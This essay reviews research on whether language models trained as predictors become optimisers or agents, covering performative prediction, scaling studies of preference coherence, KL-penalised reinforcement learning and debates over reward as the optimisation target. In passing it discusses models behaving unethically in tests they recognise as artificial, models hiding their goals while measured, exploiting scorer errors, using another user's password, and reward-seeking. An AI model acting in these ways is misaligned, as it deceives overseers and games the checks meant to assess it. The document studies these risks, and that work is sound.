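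Rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment mostly fixed the problem in both tests, because each learner left before it could benefit from what it had done. Rotation didn't work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. In that simulation, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, it caused extra change only when accuracy was above about 60%. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of influence into the simulation, so the results are evidence about training methods and show very little about how easily real readers change.

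### How far language models close the loop

According to *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, the incentive would disappear if developers scored the model only on text produced independently of it, such as text that people had already written. A model that took its own influence into account would then predict worse, and training would correct it. This condition rules out reinforcement learning from human ratings, because people would be rating the model's own output. It might also make the model bad at predicting a future in which everybody uses it.

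Current practice doesn't meet a strict reading of this condition. The web contains text by earlier language models, and a developer who trains on users' conversations is using text that a model helped to write. But the data's dependence on a model creates a reward for influence only if some step also favours a model for the effect it had.

Web pages written by an earlier model are finished before the next model's training begins, so the new model can't change them as it trains. A series of models trained this way therefore resembles Perdomo and colleagues' retraining loop, which settles without any selection. People can add selection by posting the outputs they like and discarding the rest. Training the next model on the posted outputs is much like the retraining on wins that Douglas and colleagues analysed. It would favour text that people want to post, which isn't necessarily easy to predict.

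Conversations work similarly. Suppose a model's reply leads a user to answer in a very predictable way, and the developer later trains on the whole exchange. Log loss makes the recorded reply more likely, but it would do so even if the user's answer had been surprising, so training doesn't reward the reply for making the user predictable. Training would reward the reply for its effect on the user if the developer kept only the conversations that ended well, or scored each reply by what the user did next.

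Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights while people use it, would make the loop much faster. Each update on recorded text would still leave out the second term of the derivative. But a developer who ran several versions and kept the one with the lowest error on live conversations would be doing something close to population-based training. Developers could also include the second term on purpose. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding models that do well on the data they themselves induce, and some of the algorithms it covers try to anticipate how a model will shift that data.

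Trained models may handle self-fulfilling predictions in different ways. According to *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, early tests suggested that GPT-3 simply drew on how people tend to react to its output. A stronger model might consider only self-fulfilling continuations and sample the likely ones, which would keep it near ordinary events. The post considers a model more dangerous if it uses a separate mechanism to solve for self-consistent answers, because nothing would then limit it to likely ones.

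### Acting to make a prediction true

In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, this kind of loop is the basis of agency. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems and AI alignment, explains the theory in the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. It extends predictive coding from perception to action. If the brain predicts that the hand is holding a cup of tea but the hand is empty, the brain can either change the prediction or have the hand pick up the cup. According to the theory, the same mathematics describes both responses.

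*Predictive Minds*, a paper by Kulveit and his co-authors, compares language models with such systems. During next-token training, a model receives tokens but doesn't act on their source. After release, its output changes the world because people post what it writes and follow its advice. The model learns from those changes slowly or not at all, whereas a person who moves a hand sees it move at once. On this view, letting a language model learn quickly from the effects of its output would make it more like the agents the theory describes.

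Reducing prediction error doesn't by itself explain why an animal looks for food. Kulveit says a system with no other drive would explore a little and then mostly make its surroundings more predictable. The theory adds "fixed priors", which are predictions set by evolution that can't change. A person whose body always predicts a healthy temperature can't reduce the error by getting used to the cold, so they have to find a coat. Kulveit also considers the theory unfinished, and its claim about action more controversial among neuroscientists than its claim about perception.

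The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that beliefs and desires normally work in opposite directions. A belief that doesn't match the world should change, but a person with an unmet desire tries to change the world. He pointed out that someone who expects to see a cup shouldn't be satisfied by a picture of one. Something else has to determine which errors lead to action.

A 2026 argument applies similar ideas to language models by treating them as self-predictors. On this account, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the system holds it, such as "I will pick up that glass". A goal is an expected result that depends on such actions. Post-training and system prompts supply fairly stable expectations about what the model is and does, and tools let its outputs make those expectations true. The main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that often recognised a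 test as artificial and still behaved unethically in it, supposedly because it was continuing the most coherent version of the scene. This behaviour is consistent with the account, but ordinary role play would explain it equally well. The account also has trouble explaining ambitions that seem unlikely at first, such as when an athlete pursues an Olympic medal for years without expecting to win it.

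The main reply to both views is that next-token training gives the model an easier way to remove an error than changing the world. All of the model's weights can change, so when a prediction fails, gradient descent changes the prediction. The model has no equivalent of a body temperature that must stay fixed. Log loss also doesn't reward long-run effects, such as making next year's web easier to predict.

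This reply is convincing about what next-token training rewards, but it doesn't establish what a trained model does once its weights are frozen and it has tools. Suppose the context says that the user will be on Friday's flight from Lisbon to Oslo. The most likely next line may be the command that books the flight, and when the program runs it, the statement comes true. The model has acted to fulfil a prediction, although training never rewarded it for influencing anything.

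## Whether scale alone brings agency

Murphy's question about generative models was partly about size, since he thought agency might become natural as the models got closer to simulating the world. Several studies have since measured whether larger models behave more like optimisers. Most of the models they tested had also been post-trained, so it is hard to tell the effect of size alone.

### What a larger predictor might gain

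On one view, search becomes more useful for prediction as models grow. A small model lowers its loss by learning spelling, grammar and common facts. A larger model has already learned these, so more of its remaining improvement has to come from hard text, such as proofs or chess games between strong players, where predicting the next step may require search. A large enough network would then contain a search procedure, and might come to use it for something other than prediction.

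The opposing view, that scale alone does not bring agency, follows from the prediction orthogonality thesis. On this view, a larger model writes more capable characters or more convincing incompetent ones, depending on the text, but the network itself still has no preference between outcomes.

Both expectations allow internal search to grow with model size. Wu and colleagues found that larger Pythia models benefited more from preparing for later tokens, which is some evidence of a related trend in base models. The two views differ on what happens across contexts. On the first, large base models might push toward the same outcomes whichever character they are writing as, while on the second, the outcomes should follow the prompt more closely as models grow. Seeing a large model write a very purposeful character would not distinguish between the two views, because it is consistent with both.

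### Size and post-training grow together

A new commercial model is often larger than the last one and has had more reinforcement learning too. Giving every model the same post-training wouldn't fully solve this problem, because a larger network may respond to it differently. Let $m(N, P)$ be some measure of agency in a model with $N$ parameters and post-training $P$, with $P = 0$ for a base model. Then

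$$m(N_2, P) - m(N_1, P) = \big[m(N_2, 0) - m(N_1, 0)\big] + \big[\Delta(N_2) - \Delta(N_1)\big],$$

where $\Delta(N) = m(N, P) - m(N, 0)$ is what post-training adds at that size. Only the first bracket is the effect of scale alone, and measuring it requires base models.

A clean test would use base models of several sizes from one family, all trained on the same text, along with their post-trained versions. It would score them all the same way, for instance by comparing the probabilities they give to two possible answers. It would also change the speaker described in the prompt, because a preference that changes with the speaker belongs to the character. The training text would need to be checked for chatbot output, which is common in recent web pages, because a base model could pick up an assistant's preferences just by learning to predict that output.

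Some developers also add training material meant to produce agents before post-training begins. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), which evaluates how well models explore data on their own initiative, concludes that meaningful agency needs "targeted pre-training" as well as reinforcement learning. Among Qwen2.5 models without explicit agent-oriented training, a tenfold increase in parameters raised final accuracy by less than 3% and didn't make the models explore more actively. This is evidence that scale alone doesn't produce a capable agent in the whole-system sense, at least for this model family and kind of task. However, these models may still have had other kinds of post-training.

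### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question through models' mistakes. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, whereas one that pursues nothing steadily should fail in different ways. They split a model's error on a question into two parts,

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

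Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its separate attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i},$$

where $i$ runs over the questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

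Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gets it wrong in a fraction $e$ of its attempts. If we score each attempt by squared distance, as in one of the versions of the measure Hägele and colleagues used, the error is $2e$, the squared bias is $2e^2$ and the variance is $2e(1-e)$. Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is therefore $1 - e$. A model that is wrong nine times in ten scores 0.1, and one that is wrong once in ten scores 0.9, so on this question the more accurate model has the more incoherent errors.

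The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family up to 32 billion parameters, all of which reason at length before answering. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice tests of science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). They also included SWE-bench, in which a model tries to repair real software and each attempt is scored by which tests the repaired code passes.

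They also used safety questions from an older collection by Perez and colleagues, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). These include questions about whether the model would want to preserve itself or accept changes to its training objective. The answers describe the character the model is writing, so this is closest to the simulated agent among the four senses of "optimiser". If a model answers that it wants to survive, it may only be continuing the kind of text in which an AI says so.

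The clearest result was that more of the models' error came from variance on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked an open-ended question about being disconnected.

Questions that need more reasoning also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer half had more incoherent errors, although its accuracy was about the same. This comparison controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but the way a question is built could still explain the result. Some wrong answers may seem plausible only after a long argument, so longer attempts could reach a wider range of answers.

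One commenter thought the result was trivial, because any system makes more mistakes on harder tasks and there is no reason for consistent misalignment to rise with difficulty. But the measure counts any repeated mistake as bias, including a common misconception unrelated to any goal. Harder questions could therefore have produced more repeated mistakes, though in these experiments they mostly didn't.

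The researchers ranked the difficulty of MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On easy questions, larger models' errors were less incoherent. On the hardest group, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate overall, and their accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions.

These results don't isolate the effect of scale, because every Qwen3 model in the comparison had been trained to reason. The measure doesn't quite match any of the four senses of "optimiser" either. It comes closest to steering across contexts, but it compares repeated attempts at one question. A model with a general aim would push in the same direction on different questions.

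### Copying an optimiser

One experiment in *The Hot Mess of AI* did vary size without post-training. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes to predict, token by token, the steps of a program that was minimising

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^\top A\,(x-b).$$

This function is a bowl whose lowest point is $b$. The matrix $A$ sets its shape, and the researchers made the bowl 50 times more sharply curved in its steepest direction than in its flattest. The program moved a fixed distance $\eta$ directly downhill each time:

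$$u = -\eta\, \frac{A(x-b)}{\lVert A(x-b) \rVert}.$$

Each training example gave a position $x$ and the step $u$ that the program took from it, both written in digits. After training, the transformers had to make the whole descent themselves from new starting positions, taking each step from where their previous one had led.

Larger models predicted the program's steps better, with loss falling smoothly as size increased. When the models ran descents themselves, bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The larger models' descents were therefore closer to correct on average, but differences between runs made up a greater share of their remaining error. That share, called error-incoherence, also rose during each descent at every size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to follow it reliably over many steps.

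A likely reason is that the training positions all came from the program, while in use each position came from the model's own previous step. After a small error, the model has to continue from a slightly unfamiliar position, where its next error may be larger. Sinha and colleagues found a related problem when language models had to build on their own earlier sums.

A larger model can be a better optimiser even when variance makes up a higher share of its error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a larger model cuts the squared bias from 0.5 to 0.005 and the variance from 0.5 to 0.05. Error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.91, but the total error falls from 1 to 0.055. By Flint's definition, the larger model is a much better optimiser because its descents end far closer to the target.

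This experiment measures optimisation in the whole-system sense, since the descent comes from running the model repeatedly on its own output. The network only has to work out which way is downhill from the current position, which doesn't require it to search. The training data also came entirely from an optimiser, so the experiment tests how well predictors of different sizes copy one. It doesn't test whether a predictor of ordinary text would turn into an optimiser.

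### The dispute over "incoherence"

The first version of the paper called its measure "incoherence". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a writer known as RobertM objected that this name makes it easy to confuse the measure, a statistical ratio, with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, even though it would hardly ever make a mistake and could still pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

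RobertM also disputed the abstract's summary of the results on model size. It emphasised that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but in most of the experiments that varied size, incoherence stayed flat or fell as models grew. With Google's Gemma 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. RobertM accepted that the copied optimiser was an exception, but thought it was weak evidence about misalignment, because the small models' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a different aim.

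Another commenter defended the research, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goal should fail consistently, because it would have little reason to depart from the best way of pursuing that goal. One game-playing agent, for example, learned to travel to the right instead of collecting a coin, and it reliably failed that way. On this argument, scattered errors are some evidence against competent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM replied that a model hiding its goals would look friendly but incoherent for as long as anyone was measuring it. That is a good reason not to treat scattered errors as proof of safety, though such a model would have no particular reason to get science questions wrong in scattered ways.

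Another objection was that varying behaviour is sometimes the best strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses. This matters little for the results, since a multiple-choice question has one right answer and guessing at random doesn't help, but it matters more for predictions about systems that compete, explore or negotiate.

Hägele and colleagues also claimed on theoretical grounds that language models, before reinforcement learning, "are dynamical systems, but not optimizers". A dynamical system is anything with a state and a rule for moving to the next state, and for a language model the state is the text so far. They argued that such a system has to be trained to act as an optimiser, and that this is hard because the systems that optimise a fixed loss are "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being one.

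RobertM answered the measure-zero argument with a rebuttal written by Claude Opus 4.5. The argument fails because training doesn't pick systems at random. Systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Another problem is that almost any precise property has measure zero, while a system only has to come close to optimising to be useful or dangerous.

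The weaker claim that models won't become coherent optimisers without considerable effort still stands. RobertM thought this might be trivially true and pointed out that developers are making that effort. But the claim still matters to whether scale alone brings agency, because making a predictor larger isn't the kind of effort RobertM meant. The paper's experiments with language models don't test this claim, since they don't compare a base model with its post-trained version.

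In reply, one of the researchers agreed with some of the criticism and said their use of the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The researcher said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact, and that they hadn't studied other kinds of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within one transcript are related. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety, especially for superintelligent systems. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call language models "natively" dynamical systems and describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

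The change of name resolves an apparent conflict with the time horizons that METR, which evaluates AI systems, has recorded for frontier models. Models can complete longer tasks because they make fewer errors in total, even if a larger share of those errors is scattered.

### Preferences that fit one ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported a much clearer effect of scale in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth. They then asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, swapping their order to reduce the effect of position.

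They then tried to explain each model's choices with a single ranking. In the version they used, called a Thurstonian model, every outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ depends on the gap $d$ between their average utilities, measured against their combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}, \qquad P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d).$$

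Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. The preferences are consistent in this sense if a single ranking predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fitting.

The fit improved steadily with scale. Larger models were also less likely to prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a cycle 25% of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The models also had preferences over gambles and over intermediate steps toward other outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

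Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger. They come closer than *The Hot Mess of AI* to measuring steering across contexts, because they look for one ranking behind a model's choices on many subjects. But choosing between two sentences isn't steering, and the painting test also measures only what the model says it would do.

The rival expectation predicts greater consistency too, since a better predictor should be better at keeping a character's tastes consistent, just as it is better at keeping the character's name consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, the researchers compared models with politicians by having Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answer as each politician and fitting a separate set of utilities to each. One network can therefore produce many rankings, and the ranking it gives when no speaker is named may be the assistant character's.

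Post-training is a likely source of that character. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which feature in the paper's case studies, have both been through it. For several of the paper's trends, the researchers also measure capability by MMLU score rather than parameter count. They found that more capable models have more similar preferences, and suggest that overlapping training text is responsible. This is plausible, but companies also train their assistants toward similar standards, which could have the same effect.

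### Testing the ranking

Later work has repeated the basic finding but makes the effect of size less clear. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking predicted on average 94.4% of the held-out choices of seven models. The figure was 93.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and 93.4% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found few preference cycles even in models with about 8 billion parameters. Other kinds of consistency were weaker; adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the first two often changed how a model chose between those two, which shouldn't happen if its ranking is stable.

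*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that the inconsistencies have a pattern and aren't just noise around one ranking. It tested strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}) \quad \text{whenever } p_{ij}, p_{jk} \ge \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$. The choices of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, broke this rule more than the paper's noise model allowed. The paper treats the rule as binding on every model that has one ranking plus noise. But the version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance and can break the rule too. For example, let three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. The first beats the second almost always but beats the third only 75% of the time. The violations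 are therefore good evidence against the simplest single-ranking models, and weaker evidence against the one in *Utility Engineering*. Several rankings in one network are still what we would expect if it represents several possible speakers.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes, mostly from the list in *Utility Engineering*, and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements. A model passed the test for a given statement if it chose each better version at least as often as any worse one.

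Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5%. Misreading the order doesn't explain the failures, because the models picked the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly. The pass rate didn't rise steadily with size. With reasoning switched off, it was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for Mini and 41.3% for the full model. Switching reasoning on raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, as Ajayi and colleagues point out, so comparisons like this can't isolate the effect of size. The test is also very strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure.

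An earlier test had models choose between earning points and other aims as the stakes changed. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) ran it on eight models with six themes each, and the stakes had a statistically significant effect on the choice in only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and theme. A model that always took the points would show no effect and still be consistent, so the other 25 results are weaker evidence of incoherence than they may seem.

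### With and without post-training

Ajayi and colleagues also tested GLM-4.5 before and after post-training, which is close to the comparison a clean test would need. The base model passed 10.1% of the time, and the post-trained version, with reasoning off, passed 79.5% of the time. At face value, post-training made far more difference than any change in model size in the study.

But the researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it assigned and the post-trained model by its written answers. They had each model give its most likely answer, so repeated attempts would mostly agree, and many versions would tie at a win rate of 0 or 1, which the test allows. Probabilities almost never tie exactly, so a tiny dip could fail the base model where the post-trained model would pass. On a looser measure of how steadily the choices rose or fell across the seven versions, the base model scored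 0.964 and the post-trained model 0.957. Much of the gap may therefore come from the scoring. The comparison also included only one size of base model, so it can't show whether consistency grows with scale before post-training.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, provide indirect evidence that post-training matters. They gave post-trained models more next-token training on documents describing invented facts or behaviours. They then measured how decisive the models' preferences were, on a scale from 0 (indifference between every pair of outcomes) to 100 (complete certainty). The score fell from 65.3 to 33.4 for Qwen3-14B and from 84.8 to 41.6 for Llama-3.3-70B. When they instead trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model, the scores fell only to 44.5 and 73.3.

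Training on documents may interfere with the post-training that gave the model its coherence. If so, much of the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues attributed to scale may come from post-training. The unmodified models' scores don't simply follow size either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 67.7, well below the 70-billion-parameter Llama. These models come from different families, though, and narrow training can damage a network in many ways. Measuring the same score in untouched base models of several sizes would test the post-training explanation directly.

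## How reinforcement learning moves a predictor toward maximising reward

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it writes itself, and a score determines what it learns from each attempt. Unlike a next-token predictor, it can therefore improve its score by writing something different.

### One training step

Suppose a developer wants a language model to get better at maths. The model reads a problem and samples eight answers. A program compares each final number with the right one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The training algorithm then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

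GRPO, a common algorithm for this, scores each answer relative to its group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets an "advantage" of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Leaving out some details that limit the size of each step, the weights then move in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

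where $x$ is the problem, $y_i$ is an answer and $A_i$ is its advantage. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The gradient of $\log p_\theta$ also appears in next-token training. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe reinforcement learning as a guess-and-check procedure, in which the model trains to predict its own guesses and each guess counts in proportion to its reward. But because the guesses come from the model, the average update (without the scaling within groups) follows the gradient of expected reward:

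$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

In reinforcement learning, unlike in next-token training, the model's choice at token 13 affects what it writes at token 40, and the final reward counts toward both. If answers that begin by restating the problem are correct more often, training makes that beginning more likely, even though nobody scored it separately.

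### The KL penalty

If reward is the only objective, the best policy gives all of its probability to the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The blog version of the paper describes a model that received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. The model ended up mentioning Paris as often as possible, even though one mention was enough for full reward.

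To limit this, developers often add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its probabilities away from those of the original model. Write $\pi_0$ for the original policy, $\pi$ for the new one and $\beta$ for the size of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The best policy follows from collecting the terms. Define

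$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Then $r(y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y) - \beta \log \pi_0(y) + \beta \log Z$, and substituting this into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

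Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, with initial probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Penalty | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

At $\beta = 1$ the model still mostly gives its usual answer, but at $\beta = 0.25$ it mostly gives the answer it used to give once in a hundred attempts. As $\beta$ falls from a very large value towards zero, the policy goes from an almost unchanged predictor to a maximiser, and the formula has no threshold where one turns into the other.

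### Why call it Bayesian inference?

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence, then rescales the results to add to 1. The formula for $\pi^*$ does the same, with the original model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy is exactly the original model conditioned on its text being inoffensive.

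On this reading, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty conditions a predictor, much as a prompt does. Korbak and colleagues argue that the method works because it fits the model to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. They point out that training on reward without the penalty degrades the model, while other methods that fit a target distribution work well even though they are not reinforcement learning.

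The Bayesian reading is mathematically correct, but it doesn't show that the resulting model stays close to a predictor. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 raises every likelihood to the fourth power, which is like counting the same evidence four times. Repeated retraining on successes strengthens the evidence in the same way, and Douglas and colleagues showed that it can eventually produce a maximiser.

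Commenters on the blog version disagreed about whether that would be bad. One argued that the best action usually isn't random, so a model should often settle on one output, and that developers who want variety should reward it directly. Another thought it very important to stay close to existing text, because people may never be able to give reliable feedback on questions such as whether a model is telling the truth. Someone replied that the disagreement came down to whether people want a language model to be a decision-maker that acts in the world or a model of a distribution over texts.

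The two readings also give different results when chance affects the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the formula for an agent's whole sequence of states, but a policy controls only its own actions. Suppose a safe action always earns 1, while a gamble earns 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the original model chooses each half the time. At $\beta = 0.25$, applying the formula to whole sequences gives the gamble a probability of 96%, because it gives more weight to sequences in which the gamble paid off. Reinforcement learning averages over the wins and losses, so both actions are worth 1 and the choice stays at 50%. By this measure, reinforcement learning makes a better agent than conditioning does, because it avoids the delusion that can follow from asking a predictor for a profitable trade.

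The KL penalty may also matter less in practice than in the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that adding an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Some developers leave the penalty out. PPO limits how far the policy moves in each update, but many small updates can still take it a long way. When the penalty is tiny or absent, the amount of training largely determines how close the model gets to a maximiser.

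### Choosing the best of several samples

Best-of-$n$ sampling optimises for reward without changing the model. A program draws $n$ answers from the model, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. In the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one participant counts this as optimising for reward because the process searches for high-scoring outputs. In the terms of the flight-booking example, the optimiser is the whole system, since the network writes each answer as it would without the scoring.

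An answer with original probability $p$ that outscores all the others comes back with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With the three answers above, the best of 16 samples is C about 15% of the time, and the best of 100 is C about 63% of the time. Only the order of the rewards matters here, so raising C's reward from 2 to 200 would not change these percentages. Under the KL formula, the same increase would make C almost certain at any of the penalties in the table.

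Best-of-$n$ can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as it was. Suppose one answer in a billion exploits an error in the scoring program. The best of 100 samples would be that answer at most once in ten million tries. Reinforcement learning could make it the usual answer if it, or something leading toward it, came up during training.

### Rewarding only the result

In many agent tasks, the reward arrives only after a long series of actions. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann et al., 2026) trained language models to carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal, with up to 16 turns per task. The reward was 1 if the final tests passed and 0 if they didn't, and there was no KL penalty. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so a successful attempt reinforces useful and pointless commands alike. Over many attempts, commands that raise the chance of success appear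 more often in the successful ones, so they are reinforced overall, while the reinforcement and discouragement of pointless commands average out.

This is how a reward for results alone can teach instrumental steps, which are useful only because of what they lead to. Suppose a booking model looks at the seat map first in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 30%. Of all the successful attempts, one third then began with the seat map:

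$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac13.$$

When a designer specifies only the result, training determines how the model achieves it. Training on successes would make the model look at the seat map more often, although no one asked it to or rewarded it for looking. It would also make the model use another user's password more often if that helped, unless the reward took account of it.

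Training on varied tasks can repeatedly reinforce steps that help with nearly any goal, such as keeping access to tools, while steps that help with only one task get much less reinforcement. This is good reason to expect a model to become skilled at the generally useful steps, but less reason to expect it to value them for their own sake, because within training they are useful only for completing the current task.

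The terminal experiments also show that a model can get better at acting without getting better at predicting. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on 100 held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%, but the model's predictions of the terminal's output, tested on another model's attempts, barely improved. Shrivastava and colleagues then added a next-token loss on the terminal's output, which improved the predictions sharply and raised the success rate to 63.7%.

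When the prediction loss was weighted too heavily, some models collapsed, and their attempts produced easily predicted terminal output but did nothing useful. This resembles Demski's Predict-O-Matic, but the added loss, like other updates on recorded text, doesn't directly reward commands for producing predictable output. The collapse may instead have come from the two losses competing for the same weights.

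### Does a model trained on reward want reward?

*When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses an argument by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, that reinforcement learning makes a system aim at reward only under narrow conditions. In the update formula, reward is a number that scales a change to the weights. The model doesn't need to receive it as input or represent it. A reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. If a booking model is rewarded each time a traveller gets a ticket, training strengthens the computation that finds fares and confirms orders, which need not represent reward.

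Selecting models for high reward doesn't necessarily produce models that want reward. During training, reward may always coincide with an issued ticket and a green confirmation page, so selecting for one selects equally for the others. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people mostly want other things. A model that already cared about tickets would also have a reason not to tamper with its reward, since doing so could train it to care about something else.

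One objection is that reward and task completion don't always coincide. If a scoring program sometimes accepts a broken answer, a model that aims for a high score gets more reward than one that aims for a correct answer. Gradient descent would then favour aiming for the score, provided the model encounters enough of these cases and understands them.

A participant in *When is reward ever the optimization target* makes a different objection, using a hypothetical choice between a left lever that gives a reward of 1 and a right lever that gives 0. A network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever, and keeps doing so even if the levers swap after training. A second network has memory, sees its past rewards, and is trained in an environment where the levers sometimes swap. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches to the one that gives 1, although its weights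 are frozen. The same algorithm trains both networks, but only the second adapts to changes in reward after training. Language models are more like the second network, because they can read the results of earlier actions in their context.

Language models also differ from the untrained networks in many discussions of reinforcement learning, because their earlier training included text about rewards, tests and graders. A model might write "the grader will probably check the output format" on its first attempts. If that attempt scores well, reinforcement learning strengthens that reasoning along with everything else that led to the score. Turner has since accepted that he overlooked this possibility in his original argument.

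Reward-seeking could also spread across tasks. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a post that builds simple models of how reward-seeking might emerge, suggests that training on varied tasks favours patterns of thought that work in all of them. Aiming at the score is one such pattern, since it works in any task that has a score. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis partly because it is a simple goal. But some rival goals are also simple and broadly useful, such as trying to do whatever the user asked.

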